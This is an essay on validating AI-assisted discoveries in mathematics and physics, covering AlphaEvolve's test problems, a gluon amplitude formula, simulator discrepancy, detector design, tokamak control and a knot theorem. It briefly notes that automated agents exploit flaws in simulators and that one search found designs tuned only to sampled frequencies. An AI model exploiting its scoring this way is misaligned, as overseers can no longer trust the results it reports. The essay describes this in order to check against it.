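The most common test is to rediscover a known optimum. One of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve is to write N! as a product of N whole numbers, with the smallest as large as possible. For N = 4 the answer is 2, because 24 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, while four factors of at least 3 would multiply to at least 81. AlphaEvolve improved on a benchmark program at 20 values of N between 140 and 510. A later method gave the exact optimum for each, showing that AlphaEvolve had reached it in ten cases and come within 3 of it in the rest. Rediscovery also tests the evaluator, since a score better than a proven optimum must be wrong. Georgiev and colleagues caught a faulty evaluator this way.

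In a planted-solution test, the researcher hides an answer she constructed for the search to find. To test a search like AlphaTensor, she could pick seven products at random, add up the arrays that represent them, and ask the search to reduce the sum to zero in at most seven steps. She knows a solution exists, and no published paper contains it. But random products may be easier or harder to find than the highly structured ones in matrix multiplication. Georgiev and colleagues tried a game of this type, in which AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identified about a hundred hidden functions. In the game, the program could buy a function's values at chosen points, as well as answers to questions about the function. It did better than programs that could buy only values, but was less reliable than the team had hoped.

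A third test gives the evaluator a candidate known to be invalid, which it must reject. For kissing numbers, the AlphaEvolve team placed spheres of radius 1 at distance 2 from the origin and added a penalty of 2 − d for each pair of centres whose distance d was less than 2. In the plane, six evenly spaced circles have neighbouring centres exactly 2 apart, so the penalty is zero. With seven evenly spaced circles, the distance falls to about 1.74, and the seven neighbouring pairs give a total penalty of about 1.85. An evaluator that returned zero for seven circles would be faulty.

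Testing the evaluator on one invalid candidate may not be enough to reveal a bug. A programmer might mistakenly compare each circle only with the next one in the list. The evaluator still rejects the arrangement if the list goes around the ring in order, because the penalty is positive. But it accepts the same seven circles if the list takes every second circle, going around the ring twice, because successive centres are then about 3.13 apart and the penalty is zero.

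Some theorems rule out every candidate. For example, any 17 points in the plane with no three on a line include six that form a convex hexagon. A search for 17 such points without a convex hexagon can't succeed, so a reported success would reveal an error. AlphaEvolve's best arrangement had exactly one hexagon, which is consistent with the theorem.

The fourth test is that a new formula should reduce to an old one wherever the old one is known to hold. Einstein's formula for kinetic energy, for instance, approaches ½mv² at speeds far below that of light. The test eliminates many wrong formulas but not all of them, because different formulas can have the same limit.

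### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. An exact tally depends on how one counts, since a single problem can include many cases. For example, on one problem about placing points to avoid small triangles, AlphaEvolve beat no records for points in a square but beat one for points in an equilateral triangle. More than 20 of the 67 problems include at least one improvement on the earlier result used for comparison.

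The improvements vary a lot in size and in how much help AlphaEvolve had. In a 64 × 64 grid, it found 112 points with no three forming an isosceles triangle, beating the previous record of 110. Earlier researchers had suspected that 112 was possible but had not found it in months of trying. The team had suggested that the best arrangement was probably nearly symmetric, with most points near the edge. In another problem, the goal is to find a small set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. AlphaEvolve lowered the best bound from 2.6571 to 2.6390, but only after the team showed it code for a classical construction.

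It fell clearly short on at least five problems:

| Problem | Best known value | AlphaEvolve's value |
|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence of discrepancy 2 (higher is better) | 1,160 | 200, or 380 with a hint |
| Constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality (higher is better) | 1.5675 | 1.5080, or about 1.533 with hints |
| Elementary lower bound on how common primes are (higher is better) | 0.9926 | 0.938, without being told the problem |
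| Exponent relating differences to sums in a set of integers (higher is better) | 1.2715 | about 1.21 |
| Constant in a Fourier uncertainty principle (lower is better) | 0.3102 | 0.3216 |

A sequence of +1s and −1s has discrepancy 2 if 2 is the largest absolute value of any sum of its terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on up to any point, where d can be any positive whole number.

These misses help readers interpret the searches that found nothing. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to several open conjectures, including Sidorenko's conjecture about graphs and Crouzeix's about matrices. This is weaker evidence for the conjectures than AlphaEvolve's successes alone might suggest, because, like the ribbon search, it can miss things that exist, such as the sequence of 1,160 terms. The team reported even problems they had tried only briefly, to give "an honest account of what works and what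 does not".

A mismatch can also mean that the supposedly known answer is wrong. One problem asks for which pairs of constants an inequality always holds between the roots of a polynomial and the roots of its derivative, when the polynomial's roots add up to zero. The team thought they knew the full set of pairs and used AlphaEvolve to try to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out all the others. It couldn't rule out some pairs just outside the set. The team then noticed that one of their boundary cases required all the roots to be real and of equal size, but an odd number of such roots can't add up to zero unless they are all zero. They conjectured two stronger inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

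### A formula for gluon amplitudes

A 2026 result in particle physics depended on several tests against small cases and limits. Gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, have plus or minus helicity, depending on whether they spin along or against their direction of motion. Physicists calculate a number called a scattering amplitude for a possible collision, and the square of its size gives the collision's probability. They often presumed that, at least in the leading approximation (tree level), the amplitude for more than three gluons is zero if exactly one has minus helicity.

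The usual argument is based on counting vectors. Each of the n gluons contributes a polarisation vector, which must be multiplied by another vector. With a suitable reference direction, the product of any two polarisation vectors is zero, so each must be multiplied by a momentum. At most n − 2 momenta are available, so the amplitude vanishes.

Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, point out that this choice of reference direction sometimes fails. A gluon's momentum is a product of two vectors with two components each. In the regime they call half-collinear, the first vectors of all the gluons are parallel, and the polarisation vectors become infinite. This regime requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so a collider can't test the result directly. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual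 Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derives the general vanishing in another way and notes the half-collinear amplitudes as an exception.

According to a news roundup by Anthropic (2026), the physicists worked out the amplitudes for three to six gluons by hand, and OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro then simplified the expressions and found a pattern. The general expression for six gluons has 32 terms, but it becomes much simpler when one minus gluon decays into plus gluons.

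Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the second vectors of the gluons, which add up to zero. For vᵢ = (a, b) and vⱼ = (c, d), let [i, j] = bc − ad, and let s(i, j) be its sign, +1 or −1. After removing factors common to every case, the amplitudes for such a decay are:

- three gluons: ½(s(1,2) + s(2,3))
- four gluons: ¼(s(1,2) + s(2,3))(s(3,4) + s(4,1))

Five gluons give three such factors and six give four. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured that, for n gluons, the amplitude is the product of

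½(s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2…m)), for m = 2, 3, …, n − 1,

where 2…m stands for the sum v₂ + … + vₘ. Each factor is −1, 0 or 1, so the amplitude is too.

A reader can check the simplified formula in one small case, with v₂ = (1, 0), v₃ = (1, 1), v₄ = (1, 3) and v₁ = (−3, −4). The four signs s(1,2), s(2,3), s(3,4) and s(4,1) are all −1, so the formula gives ¼ × (−2) × (−2) = 1. The four-gluon expression before simplification, ½(s(2,3)s(4,1) + s(1,2)s(3,4)), also gives 1. Swapping v₂ and v₃ makes both expressions 0.

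The general formula came from the cases with three to six gluons, so those cases are weak evidence for it. A pattern in small cases can fail in larger ones. For example, drawing every line between points on a circle divides its interior into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but 31 rather than 32 for six.

Weinberg's soft theorem provides a limiting case for every n. As the energy of gluon n goes to zero, the amplitude must become the one for n − 1 gluons multiplied by ½(s(n−1, n) + s(n, 1)). The last factor in the conjecture, with m = n − 1, is ½(s(n−1, n) + s(1, 2…n−1)). The vectors sum to zero, so v₂ + … + vₙ₋₁ = −v₁ − vₙ, and since [1, 1] = 0, s(1, 2…n−1) equals s(n, 1). The last factor is therefore the one the theorem requires, and the other factors are the formula for n − 1 gluons.

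Guevara and colleagues also tested the formula against relations between amplitudes for different orderings of the gluons. One of these, U(1) decoupling, requires the amplitudes to sum to zero when one gluon is placed at every possible position among the others. For three gluons with amplitude s(1,2), for example, the other ordering gives s(1,3). Since v₃ = −v₁ − v₂, this equals −s(1,2), and the two cancel. They also checked the more general Kleiss–Kuijf relations and cyclicity, which requires the amplitude to stay the same when the first gluon moves to the end of the list. To check cyclicity, they had to extend the formula to decays of the other gluons.

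A wrong formula could still pass all these tests if its error disappeared in the soft limit and cancelled in the relations. The Berends–Giele recursion is a stronger test, which builds an amplitude from those of smaller groups of gluons. It is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams, so a formula that satisfies it for every n is correct. An internal OpenAI model used the recursion to prove the conjecture. In this type of decay, all but one of the recursion's terms vanish, and the remaining term can be rearranged into the product. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the model took 12 hours, and the physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

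*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) uses a similar small-case check for gravity. The five-particle amplitude expands into 44 terms, but in one region it reduces to a product of three factors, which agrees with a formula derived earlier in the paper.

### How much a run of passes shows

Suppose a tool fails on a fraction p of cases, and a researcher tests it on n independent cases. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes them all, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

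Sixty passes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%, since a tool that failed 5% of the time would still pass sixty tests in a row about once in 22 attempts. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 passes in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The calculation is wrong if the researcher leaves out failures. Suppose a team runs 67 tests, fails 7 and publishes only the 60 passes. A reader would put the failure rate at 5% or less, though the team observed more than 10%.

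The cases must also resemble a random sample of the cases in which people will use the tool. One of the 67 problems, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangles as possible while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The evaluator tested programs only when n was a perfect square, and AlphaEvolve found a program that was optimal for those values but inconsistent for others. Sixty passes on perfect squares would provide no bound for other values, such as n = 37.

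Success on small cases may not carry over to larger ones. On a problem about sums and products modulo a prime, AlphaEvolve slightly beat the expected growth rate for primes near a billion, but Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the numbers being relatively small and would not last for larger primes. Sixty variants of one packing problem may not be independent tests, because they may all pass or fail for the same reason. Solved problems may also be easier than unsolved ones, and a language model may have seen their answers in training.

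Tests of a search must also resemble the candidates it selects, so running the whole search on sixty known problems and checking each winner is better than scoring sixty random candidates. Georgiev and colleagues typically needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, so sixty such tests are feasible. Setting up 3,000 at three hours each would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

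## The view that physics claims need a second model or an experiment

Physicists could settle the gluon formula on paper because it describes what an existing theory implies. They can't settle a detector design that way because it comes with a prediction about real equipment, made by a simulator that contains only the physics its programmers put in. Many researchers therefore want evidence from outside the simulator, either from a second model with different assumptions or from a measurement.

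Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, hold a moderate version of this view. They want AI systems to use simulations to filter out bad ideas before anyone pays for laboratory time, but they don't accept simulations as like-for-like replacements for experiments. Simulations are often crude approximations, and automated agents are particularly good at finding and exploiting their flaws.

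### Why a simulator can't reveal what it leaves out

Suppose a simulator of a laser experiment ignores heat. It is accurate for a laboratory where the mirrors barely warm up, but badly wrong for one where they warm up and bend. A researcher can't determine which laboratory she is in by rerunning the simulator, trying a different search or scoring a million more designs, because any calculation that uses only the simulator gives the same answer for both. These checks can still find mistakes in the code, such as a beam splitter that creates energy.

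Statisticians write the relation between a simulator and the world as

observation = simulator(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise.

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan made a version of this equation standard in 2001. Here x stands for the settings the experimenter chooses, and θ for unknown constants she estimates by fitting the simulator to data. The discrepancy is the error that remains at the best value of θ. Averaging many measurements reduces the noise, which varies from one measurement to the next, but leaves the discrepancy unchanged.

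Fitting a simulator's parameters to data can hide a discrepancy between the simulator and the real system. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes a computer-controlled "light tunnel" in which light passes through two rotatable polarisers. A simple simulator gives the intensity as θ cos²x, where θ is the brightness of the lamp and x is the angle between the polarisers. Suppose, in an invented example, that the real polarisers also leak 2 units of light at every angle, so that the true intensity is 100 cos²x + 2. At 0°, 30° and 45°, the experimenter measures 102, 77 and 52. The least-squares fit is θ = 102.5, which predicts 102.5, 76.9 and 51.2. If the noise is about 1 unit, the fit looks excellent, but the estimated brightness is 2.5% too high because the higher θ compensates for most of the leak.

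Now a search looks for the angle that blocks the most light. It picks 90°, where the simulator predicts complete darkness, but the real tunnel still lets through 2 units. The simulator fit well at the angles where the experimenter had data, but the search moved away from those angles. She would need many repeat measurements at the original angles to notice the small misfit there, whereas one measurement at 90° would show the problem immediately.

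Adding a discrepancy term to the fit helps with prediction, but it doesn't recover the true brightness. A brightness of 100 with a discrepancy of 2 matches the data exactly, and so does a brightness of 102 with a discrepancy of 2 − 2cos²x. To choose between them, the experimenter needs outside information, such as a separate measurement of the lamp.

### Checking a design against better models

Researchers can run a series of checks between a simulation and a full experiment, each more expensive and less dependent on the original simulator than the last. Designs for gravitational-wave detectors provide examples of the less expensive checks. Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime from events such as colliding black holes. The LIGO observatories detect them by sending laser light along two perpendicular arms, each 4 km long, and comparing the light that returns.

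In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a program called Urania to search for better detector layouts. Urania starts from a grid of mirrors, beam splitters and lasers with up to 463 adjustable numbers. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so the program can change the layout by adjusting these numbers gradually. It follows the gradient of the score instead of using reinforcement learning. An established simulator, Finesse, computes each design's sensitivity over a band of frequencies, and the score also penalizes too much laser power.

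After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the team had 50 designs that beat Voyager, a proposed successor to the current LIGO detectors. They had first optimised more than 50 of Voyager's parameters for each band, so the gains come from new layouts. The best design for studying merged neutron stars is on average 4.1 times as sensitive, so it could detect events 4.1 times as far away, in a volume about 69 times as large.

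The easiest check is to rerun the winner at a finer numerical resolution. Urania scores each design at 100 frequencies per band. When the team used fewer, the program found designs with very narrow resonances exactly at the sampled frequencies. With 11 evenly spaced samples between 800 and 3,000 Hz, for example, a design could get a superb score while being useful only within 1 Hz of each sample, or about 1% of the band. Computing the sensitivity between the samples reveals such designs. However, a finer grid only solves the same equations more accurately.

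A separately written program can also catch coding mistakes. Krenn and a co-author (2025) presented a new interferometer simulator that closely follows Finesse but computes gradients much more efficiently. Any disagreement between the two programs about a design has to be explained. If they agree, a coding mistake is less likely, but both may still leave out the same physics. The new program treats light as plane waves, for instance, so it can't show whether the beams in a design would have compatible shapes.

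To save time, some researchers instead replace the slow simulator with neural networks trained to imitate it, as Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) do in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*. A design found this way could score well because of an error in the network as well as one in the simulator, so the first check is to run the design through the simulator.

A second model that includes more physics can show that the first left out something important. Urania's main comparisons included quantum noise and laser noise but not thermal noise, the jitter caused by heat in the mirrors' coatings. When the team calculated thermal noise for three hand-simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities (pairs of mirrors between which light bounces back and forth). In a short cavity the beam hits a smaller spot on each mirror, so it averages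 the jitter over less of the surface. After the team raised the minimum cavity length from 10 cm to 5 m and optimised again, the designs kept their advantage in quantum noise. One design still needs better coatings to achieve its full improvement at low frequencies.

This check worked because the team knew that thermal noise mattered and how to calculate it. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page about the same designs, lists further effects that the search left out, including ground vibration, motion of the mirrors' suspensions and alignment errors, and warns that adding them may change which layouts are best. The page also lists thermal noise among the effects that Urania scored and laser noise among those it didn't, which contradicts the paper. Anyone planning to build one of the designs would need to resolve this contradiction first.

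### Manufacturing tolerance

A design that works at exactly the specified values may fail when a workshop makes it slightly wrong. Near a resonance, performance often follows

1/(1 + (Δ/γ)²),

where Δ is the error in some parameter and γ is the linewidth, defined here as the error that halves the performance. With no error, the score is a perfect 1. With an error of three linewidths, it is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Keeping 90% of the performance requires an error of at most a third of a linewidth.

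These errors can be tiny. For the spacing between the two mirrors of a cavity, γ is the wavelength divided by four times the finesse, a number that grows with how long the light bounces between them. With a wavelength of 2 micrometres and a finesse of 1,000, γ is half a nanometre. An error of 1.5 nanometres, the width of a few atoms, would cut the stored light by 90%. No workshop can place mirrors that accurately, so real instruments continually measure the error and move the mirrors to correct it. Properties fixed during manufacture, such as how much light a coating transmits, can't be corrected this way.

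A search that assumes perfect parts does not penalize narrow resonances. Suppose design A scores 1 with a linewidth of γ, and design B scores 0.8 with a linewidth of 10γ. The search ranks A higher, but a manufacturing error of 3γ would reduce A's score to 0.1 and B's only to about 0.73.

Small errors also combine. If ten parts are each off by a third of a linewidth, each error reduces performance by 10%, and the effects multiply, performance falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of its design value. A researcher who changed one part at a time would see only the individual 10% losses, so she also needs to change all the parameters at once, within the tolerances the workshop can achieve.

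Krenn and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their three simplified designs. They first shifted single parameters up and down by 1% and by 0.1%. After each shift, the program retuned the settings an operator could adjust, such as laser power and phase. Retuning recovered most of the lost sensitivity, and the cases where it didn't showed which parts would need the most careful manufacture. They then perturbed all the parameters at random, by about one part in 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000, and retuned again. The designs lost sensitivity, but the team judged them "not unreasonably sensitive". Caltech Experimental Gravity puts the tightest tolerances at about 0.1% for some beam splitters, while other parts can be off by 10%.

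The search score didn't include robustness, though Krenn and colleagues suggest adding it. A tolerance test also can't vary anything the simulator leaves out. If the simulator doesn't model mirror tilt, no number of random trials will show its effect.

### From a bench test to the full experiment

In a bench test, researchers build a small version of a device or one critical part of it, so the test includes physics that nobody thought to model. Gamella and colleagues built their light tunnel, and a similar wind tunnel, as cheap test systems for algorithms that researchers otherwise try mainly on simulated data. One algorithm for inferring causes from measurements over time did about as well as random guessing on the wind tunnel, even though the data matched the conditions the algorithm was intended for.

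A bench test may still differ from the full instrument in size, power or temperature, so the last step is to run the whole experiment. Even then, someone has to interpret the result. After A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making dozens of new materials, critics disputed whether the lab had identified them correctly.

In quantum optics, the full experiment often fits on a bench. In 2016 Krenn and colleagues in Vienna described Melvin, a program that combined optical components at random, calculated the resulting quantum state and kept setups with the desired entanglement. One of its designs was for a state of three photons, each entangled in three levels. Melnikov and colleagues' learning agent later looked for this type of state, called (3,3,3), in simulation.

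In 2018 Manuel Erhard and colleagues, including Krenn, reported building an experiment based on Melvin's design. To show that it worked, they had to rule out simpler states. The target state is an equal combination of |000⟩, |111⟩ and |222⟩, where each digit gives the level of one photon. A state that uses only the first two terms has an overlap (fidelity) of at most 2/3 with the target. The measured fidelity was higher, so the experiment had produced entanglement that used all three levels.

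Other automated designs led to unexpected methods. Dharna and colleagues mention proposals that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. In one method, called path identity, experimenters line up several crystals so that nobody can tell which one emitted a pair of photons, and the possibilities combine into a single entangled state. A group in Vienna demonstrated the method for high-dimensional entanglement in 2020.

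These experiments show that the simulators left out nothing that would have stopped the chosen designs from working. They are weaker evidence about unbuilt designs. Rithvik (2025) notes in *Anubuddhi* that a later program, PyTheus, found more than 100 experimental configurations. Physicists build the designs that look most promising and practical, so the success rate among built designs is probably higher than it would be in a random sample.

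The gravitational-wave designs have not reached that stage. Krenn and colleagues call them candidates for future upgrades, because most would need neither extreme changes to the existing LIGO sites nor new kilometre-long vacuum tubes. According to the Space.com article *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, a few could become upgrades after successful testing. Klimesch's follow-up, *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, still presents the project as a computational search. No kilometre-scale observatory uses one of the new layouts, and it is unclear whether anyone has built even a small prototype.

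A bench test could answer some of the open questions. Many of the designs use two lasers whose light waves must stay precisely in step, which Krenn and colleagues say might be difficult with current technology. Engineers could test whether two lasers can be kept in step, or try the team's alternative of splitting the light from a single laser. Testing the full sensitivity to gravitational waves would require kilometre-long arms.

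### Controlling plasma in the TCV tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for research into nuclear fusion. It uses magnetic fields to keep a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles, away from the walls. In the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, 19 coils control the plasma's position and shape. An elongated plasma is unstable, so the control system has to adjust the coils' voltages thousands of times a second.

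In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, reported in *Nature* that they had used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to control a plasma with magnetic coils. A single network took in the magnetic measurements and set all the coil voltages, replacing the separate controllers that engineers usually design for the plasma's position, current and shape. The reward specified the shape and current the team wanted.

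The network learned entirely in a simulator. The simulator calculated the currents in the coils and the vessel, and found the plasma's shape from the balance between magnetic force and pressure. But it did not model in detail how heat and particles move through the plasma, which affects how pressure and current are distributed inside it. The team described these distributions with a few parameters, which they varied at random during training over ranges based on earlier experiments. They also added delays, sensor noise and voltage offsets. To score well, the network had to work under all of these conditions, not just at one exact setting of the simulator.

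Random variation doesn't help where the simulator is wrong at every setting. The team knew of some regimes like this, so they used the reward to steer the network away from them and ended the simulated run if the plasma entered one anyway. They enforced limits on the coil currents the same way. In terms of the equation above, they kept the search away from values of x where they expected a large discrepancy, an approach that depends on knowing where the simulator fails.

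On the real machine, a conventional controller started each discharge and then handed control to the network, which the team had not retrained for TCV. In one test, the typical error was less than a centimetre for the plasma's boundary, and the error in its current was less than 1%. Other networks produced highly elongated plasmas and a shape planned for ITER, the large international tokamak. One kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second.

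This is strong evidence that those networks can control TCV under similar conditions, but weaker evidence that they could control a larger tokamak, where other physics may matter more. TCV is also unusually well suited to such a test, because its discharges last only a few seconds and a failed one does little harm. In a machine the size of a power plant, suddenly losing control of the plasma could cause serious damage.

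More recently, researchers have tried to learn the discrepancy from data. In 2025 Allen Wang of MIT and colleagues studied how to safely shut down a TCV discharge, which is hard to simulate. They combined physics equations with a neural network trained on 311 earlier discharges, only five of which were in the high-performance regime most relevant to reactors. They used reinforcement learning to plan shutdowns that would avoid instabilities even if the model was somewhat wrong. In experiments, these shutdowns improved on earlier ones.

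For one experiment, the team made their prediction before running a discharge with 20% more current than the baseline. A successful advance prediction is stronger evidence than a good fit, because nobody can adjust θ after seeing the result. But 20% more current is a small extrapolation, and a model that learns its corrections from data may fail further from that data.

In October 2025 Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced a partnership to plan the operation of SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth was still building, using a fast plasma simulator called TORAX. SPARC had not yet run, so it had produced no data to learn from. The plans can draw on experience from other tokamaks, but only experiments on SPARC can show how well they work there.

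### What current design agents leave untested

Systems built on language models can now design an experiment and run it in simulation. *QuOptLab* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a virtual optics laboratory with a robotic arm and cameras. One task was to measure the thickness of roughly 500-nanometre films using interference between light waves. The agent could calibrate its method on five films of known thickness, and the team tested it on another twenty. In the best run under normal conditions, the mean squared error on the test films fell from 7.13 to 0.066 square nanometres over six rounds, a drop in typical error from about 2.7 to 0.26 nanometres.

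The separate test films guard against a method that works only on the five calibration films. However, the same program generated all 25 films, with random variations in the slope of the surface beneath each one. The agent suspected that these variations were causing errors, added a partial correction and tuned it on the calibration films. Real surfaces may have different flaws, and for those the correction could be too small or even make the measurement worse.

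In a second task, the agent improved a tapered structure that carries light from a chip to an optical fibre. Its best design raised the simulated efficiency from 85.81% to 91.98%. Li and colleagues say that both sets of gains depend on the assumptions of their virtual laboratory, and that they have not yet shown that the methods and designs work in a physical one. They plan to make and measure some of the structures. They also want to check the simulator's numerical accuracy and formally verify parts of its code against the governing equations.

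Anubuddhi, Rithvik's system, turns a one-line request into a quantum-optics design and a program that simulates it. A language model then scores how well the simulation matches the design, from 0 to 10. One design, for a source of photons entangled in two properties, scored 9. Yet its simulation predicted about 60 billion photon pairs per second, when a realistic rate is between 10,000 and a million per crystal. It also predicted 2.7 billion counts per second from each detector, although such detectors can usually register at most 10 million.

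Rithvik concludes that a high score shows that the simulation has the right components and type of physics, while the numerical predictions need expert review. This distinction is useful, but some simulations also omit physics that determines whether the design would work at all. One design converts infrared photons to visible ones in a crystal with a repeating structure. It specifies the crystal's temperature and the length of each repeat, both of which must be right for the light waves to stay in step. The simulation omits both numbers and uses an arbitrary conversion strength instead, so it would predict the same 5.9% efficiency even if the crystal were entirely unsuitable. Another simulation assumes that photons from two separate sources arrive at exactly the same time, so it can't test whether they would overlap closely enough to interfere.

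Checking numbers against known detector limits or standard tables would catch the impossible count rates. A more detailed model could include the crystal's temperature and the photons' arrival times. Only an experiment would include the effects that Rithvik and the language model hadn't thought of.

### Claims that no experiment can reach

One reply is that this standard would exclude much of theoretical physics. Some theories make no predictions that existing instruments can test. Computer searches for possible universes in string theory are a prominent example. Other theories can be tested only in principle, or at enormous cost. Tomašev and colleagues point out that tests in particle physics can require facilities such as the Large Hadron Collider, which take years to build, and that AI systems would have to compete for access to them.

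But some claims are only about a theory, not about the world. The gluon formula, for example, needed a proof rather than an experiment. A search through string theory can establish similar results if its candidates satisfy the theory's equations, and a second, independent calculation can check that they do.

Some physics claims can be tested by observation instead of a controlled experiment. Astronomers can't set off a supernova, but they can make a prediction and test it when one occurs. If neither an experiment nor an observation is possible, a second model can still show whether a result depends on a particular approximation. But if both models assume the same untested theory, their agreement is no evidence that the theory is true.

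## The view that an expert must understand the result

Proofs, comparisons with known cases and experiments can all help determine whether a candidate is correct. Before they accept it, many mathematicians and physicists also want someone who knows the field to understand what the candidate claims and why it works.

In much of theoretical physics, the case for expert understanding rests on catching mistakes, because no program can check the whole argument. In mathematics a program often can, so the case rests more on the purpose of mathematics. William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics*, that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand the subject, not just when they add theorems to it. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of work whose real product is human understanding. Peter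 Scholze, a Fields medallist, gives the same goal in a comment published by the University of Edinburgh, which welcomes the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a call for action that the International Mathematical Union endorses. None of this implies that a checked proof is doubtful because nobody has read it.

Experts do at least five things that a scoring program doesn't:

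- They name missing constraints before the search begins, as the TCV tokamak team did when they steered their network away from conditions that the simulator modelled badly.
- They read a formal statement to see whether it means what it should. Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.
- They recognise known results. Nothing in the score could have told Wagner that Stevanović had already refuted the same conjecture.
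- They judge significance. A program can count the 843 pairs of knots that the ribbon search excluded, but it takes a topologist to say how little they support the smooth Poincaré conjecture.
- They extract ideas that work elsewhere, as Wagner did with the shape that his best failed candidates shared.

### From a prediction to a theorem about knots

The theorem about knot signatures began with a neural network's prediction, and reaching it required several of these skills. Some of the quantities topologists use to describe knots are algebraic, such as the signature σ. Others are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot, and apply to hyperbolic knots, those whose surrounding space has a natural geometry of constant negative curvature. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered link between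 the two kinds.

The researchers trained a network to predict σ from a list of geometric measurements, and its success suggested that σ was related to them. To find out which measurements mattered, they calculated the derivative of the network's output with respect to each input. A large derivative means that a small change in that measurement has a large effect on the prediction. Three measurements had noticeably larger derivatives than the rest, and a second network given only those three was almost as accurate.

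All three measurements describe the cusp, a region around the knot whose boundary is a torus with flat geometry. Cutting this torus open gives a parallelogram, which mathematicians draw in the complex plane. One side, λ, represents a curve that runs once along the knot, and the other, μ, a curve that circles it once. By convention, λ is a positive real number and μ is complex. The three measurements were λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ.

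The network did not supply a formula. The mathematicians found that one combination of the three numbers was close to 2σ, and they named it the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ)/|μ|²

The slope is zero when the parallelogram is a rectangle and grows as it leans over. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) describes a 12-crossing knot with λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.284 + 0.515i. Since |μ|² is about 1.913, the slope is 27.72 × (−1.284)/1.913, or about −18.6. The signature σ is −8, so 2σ is −16.

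The team first conjectured that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂,

where vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot. Several large datasets supported this, but it is false. Take a suitable knot in which three strands run side by side in the same direction, and twist them together through q full turns. As q grows, each extra turn lowers the slope by about 9 but lowers 2σ by only about 8, so the gap grows by about 1 per turn. The volume stays below a fixed limit however large q is, so the gap eventually exceeds any bound of the conjectured form. A random sample is unlikely to include knots with hundreds of turns in one place, which is presumably why the data looked so favourable.

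Heavy twisting does affect another geometric quantity. It creates a very short closed loop around the twisted strands, and this makes the injectivity radius small. At a given point, the injectivity radius is the radius of the largest ball that can grow around the point without running into itself. The quantity inj(K) is the smallest such radius anywhere outside the cusp. It was among the next most important measurements in the analysis of the network, and the team used it to repair the conjecture. They proved that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

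|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) inj(K)⁻³.

The left side is the gap between twice the signature and the natural slope. The right side is the limit on that gap, which is larger for knots with more volume or shorter loops. Halving the injectivity radius multiplies the limit by eight. The knots the team examined showed that c must be at least 0.234, and the team suggested that 0.3 might be enough.

The bound can be very loose. In the twisted examples, the short loop's length shrinks roughly as 1/q², so the allowance grows as q⁶ while the gap grows only as q. A refined version of the theorem drops the injectivity radius and instead corrects the slope for each short loop that links the knot an odd number of times. The remaining error is at most proportional to the volume.

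The proof also shows why the two quantities are close. The mathematicians divided the space around the knot into at most a constant times vol(K) inj(K)⁻³ tetrahedra. From these they built a surface whose edge follows the knot at roughly the natural slope. An older theorem, by Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland, gives the signature in terms of any surface with the knot as its edge. Part of the signature comes from the slope of the edge and the rest from the surface itself, and a surface built from few tetrahedra can't contribute much.

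The team could then apply the theorem to other questions. Removing a tube around a hyperbolic knot and gluing it back differently usually gives another hyperbolic space. The exceptions must lie near −slope(K), so they should usually lie near −2σ(K) as well. For the well-known (−2, 3, 7) pretzel knot, −2σ is 16, −slope is about 18.2, and every nontrivial exception lies between 16 and 20. As far as the team knew, nobody had noticed this connection with the signature before.

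### Supervising a physics calculation

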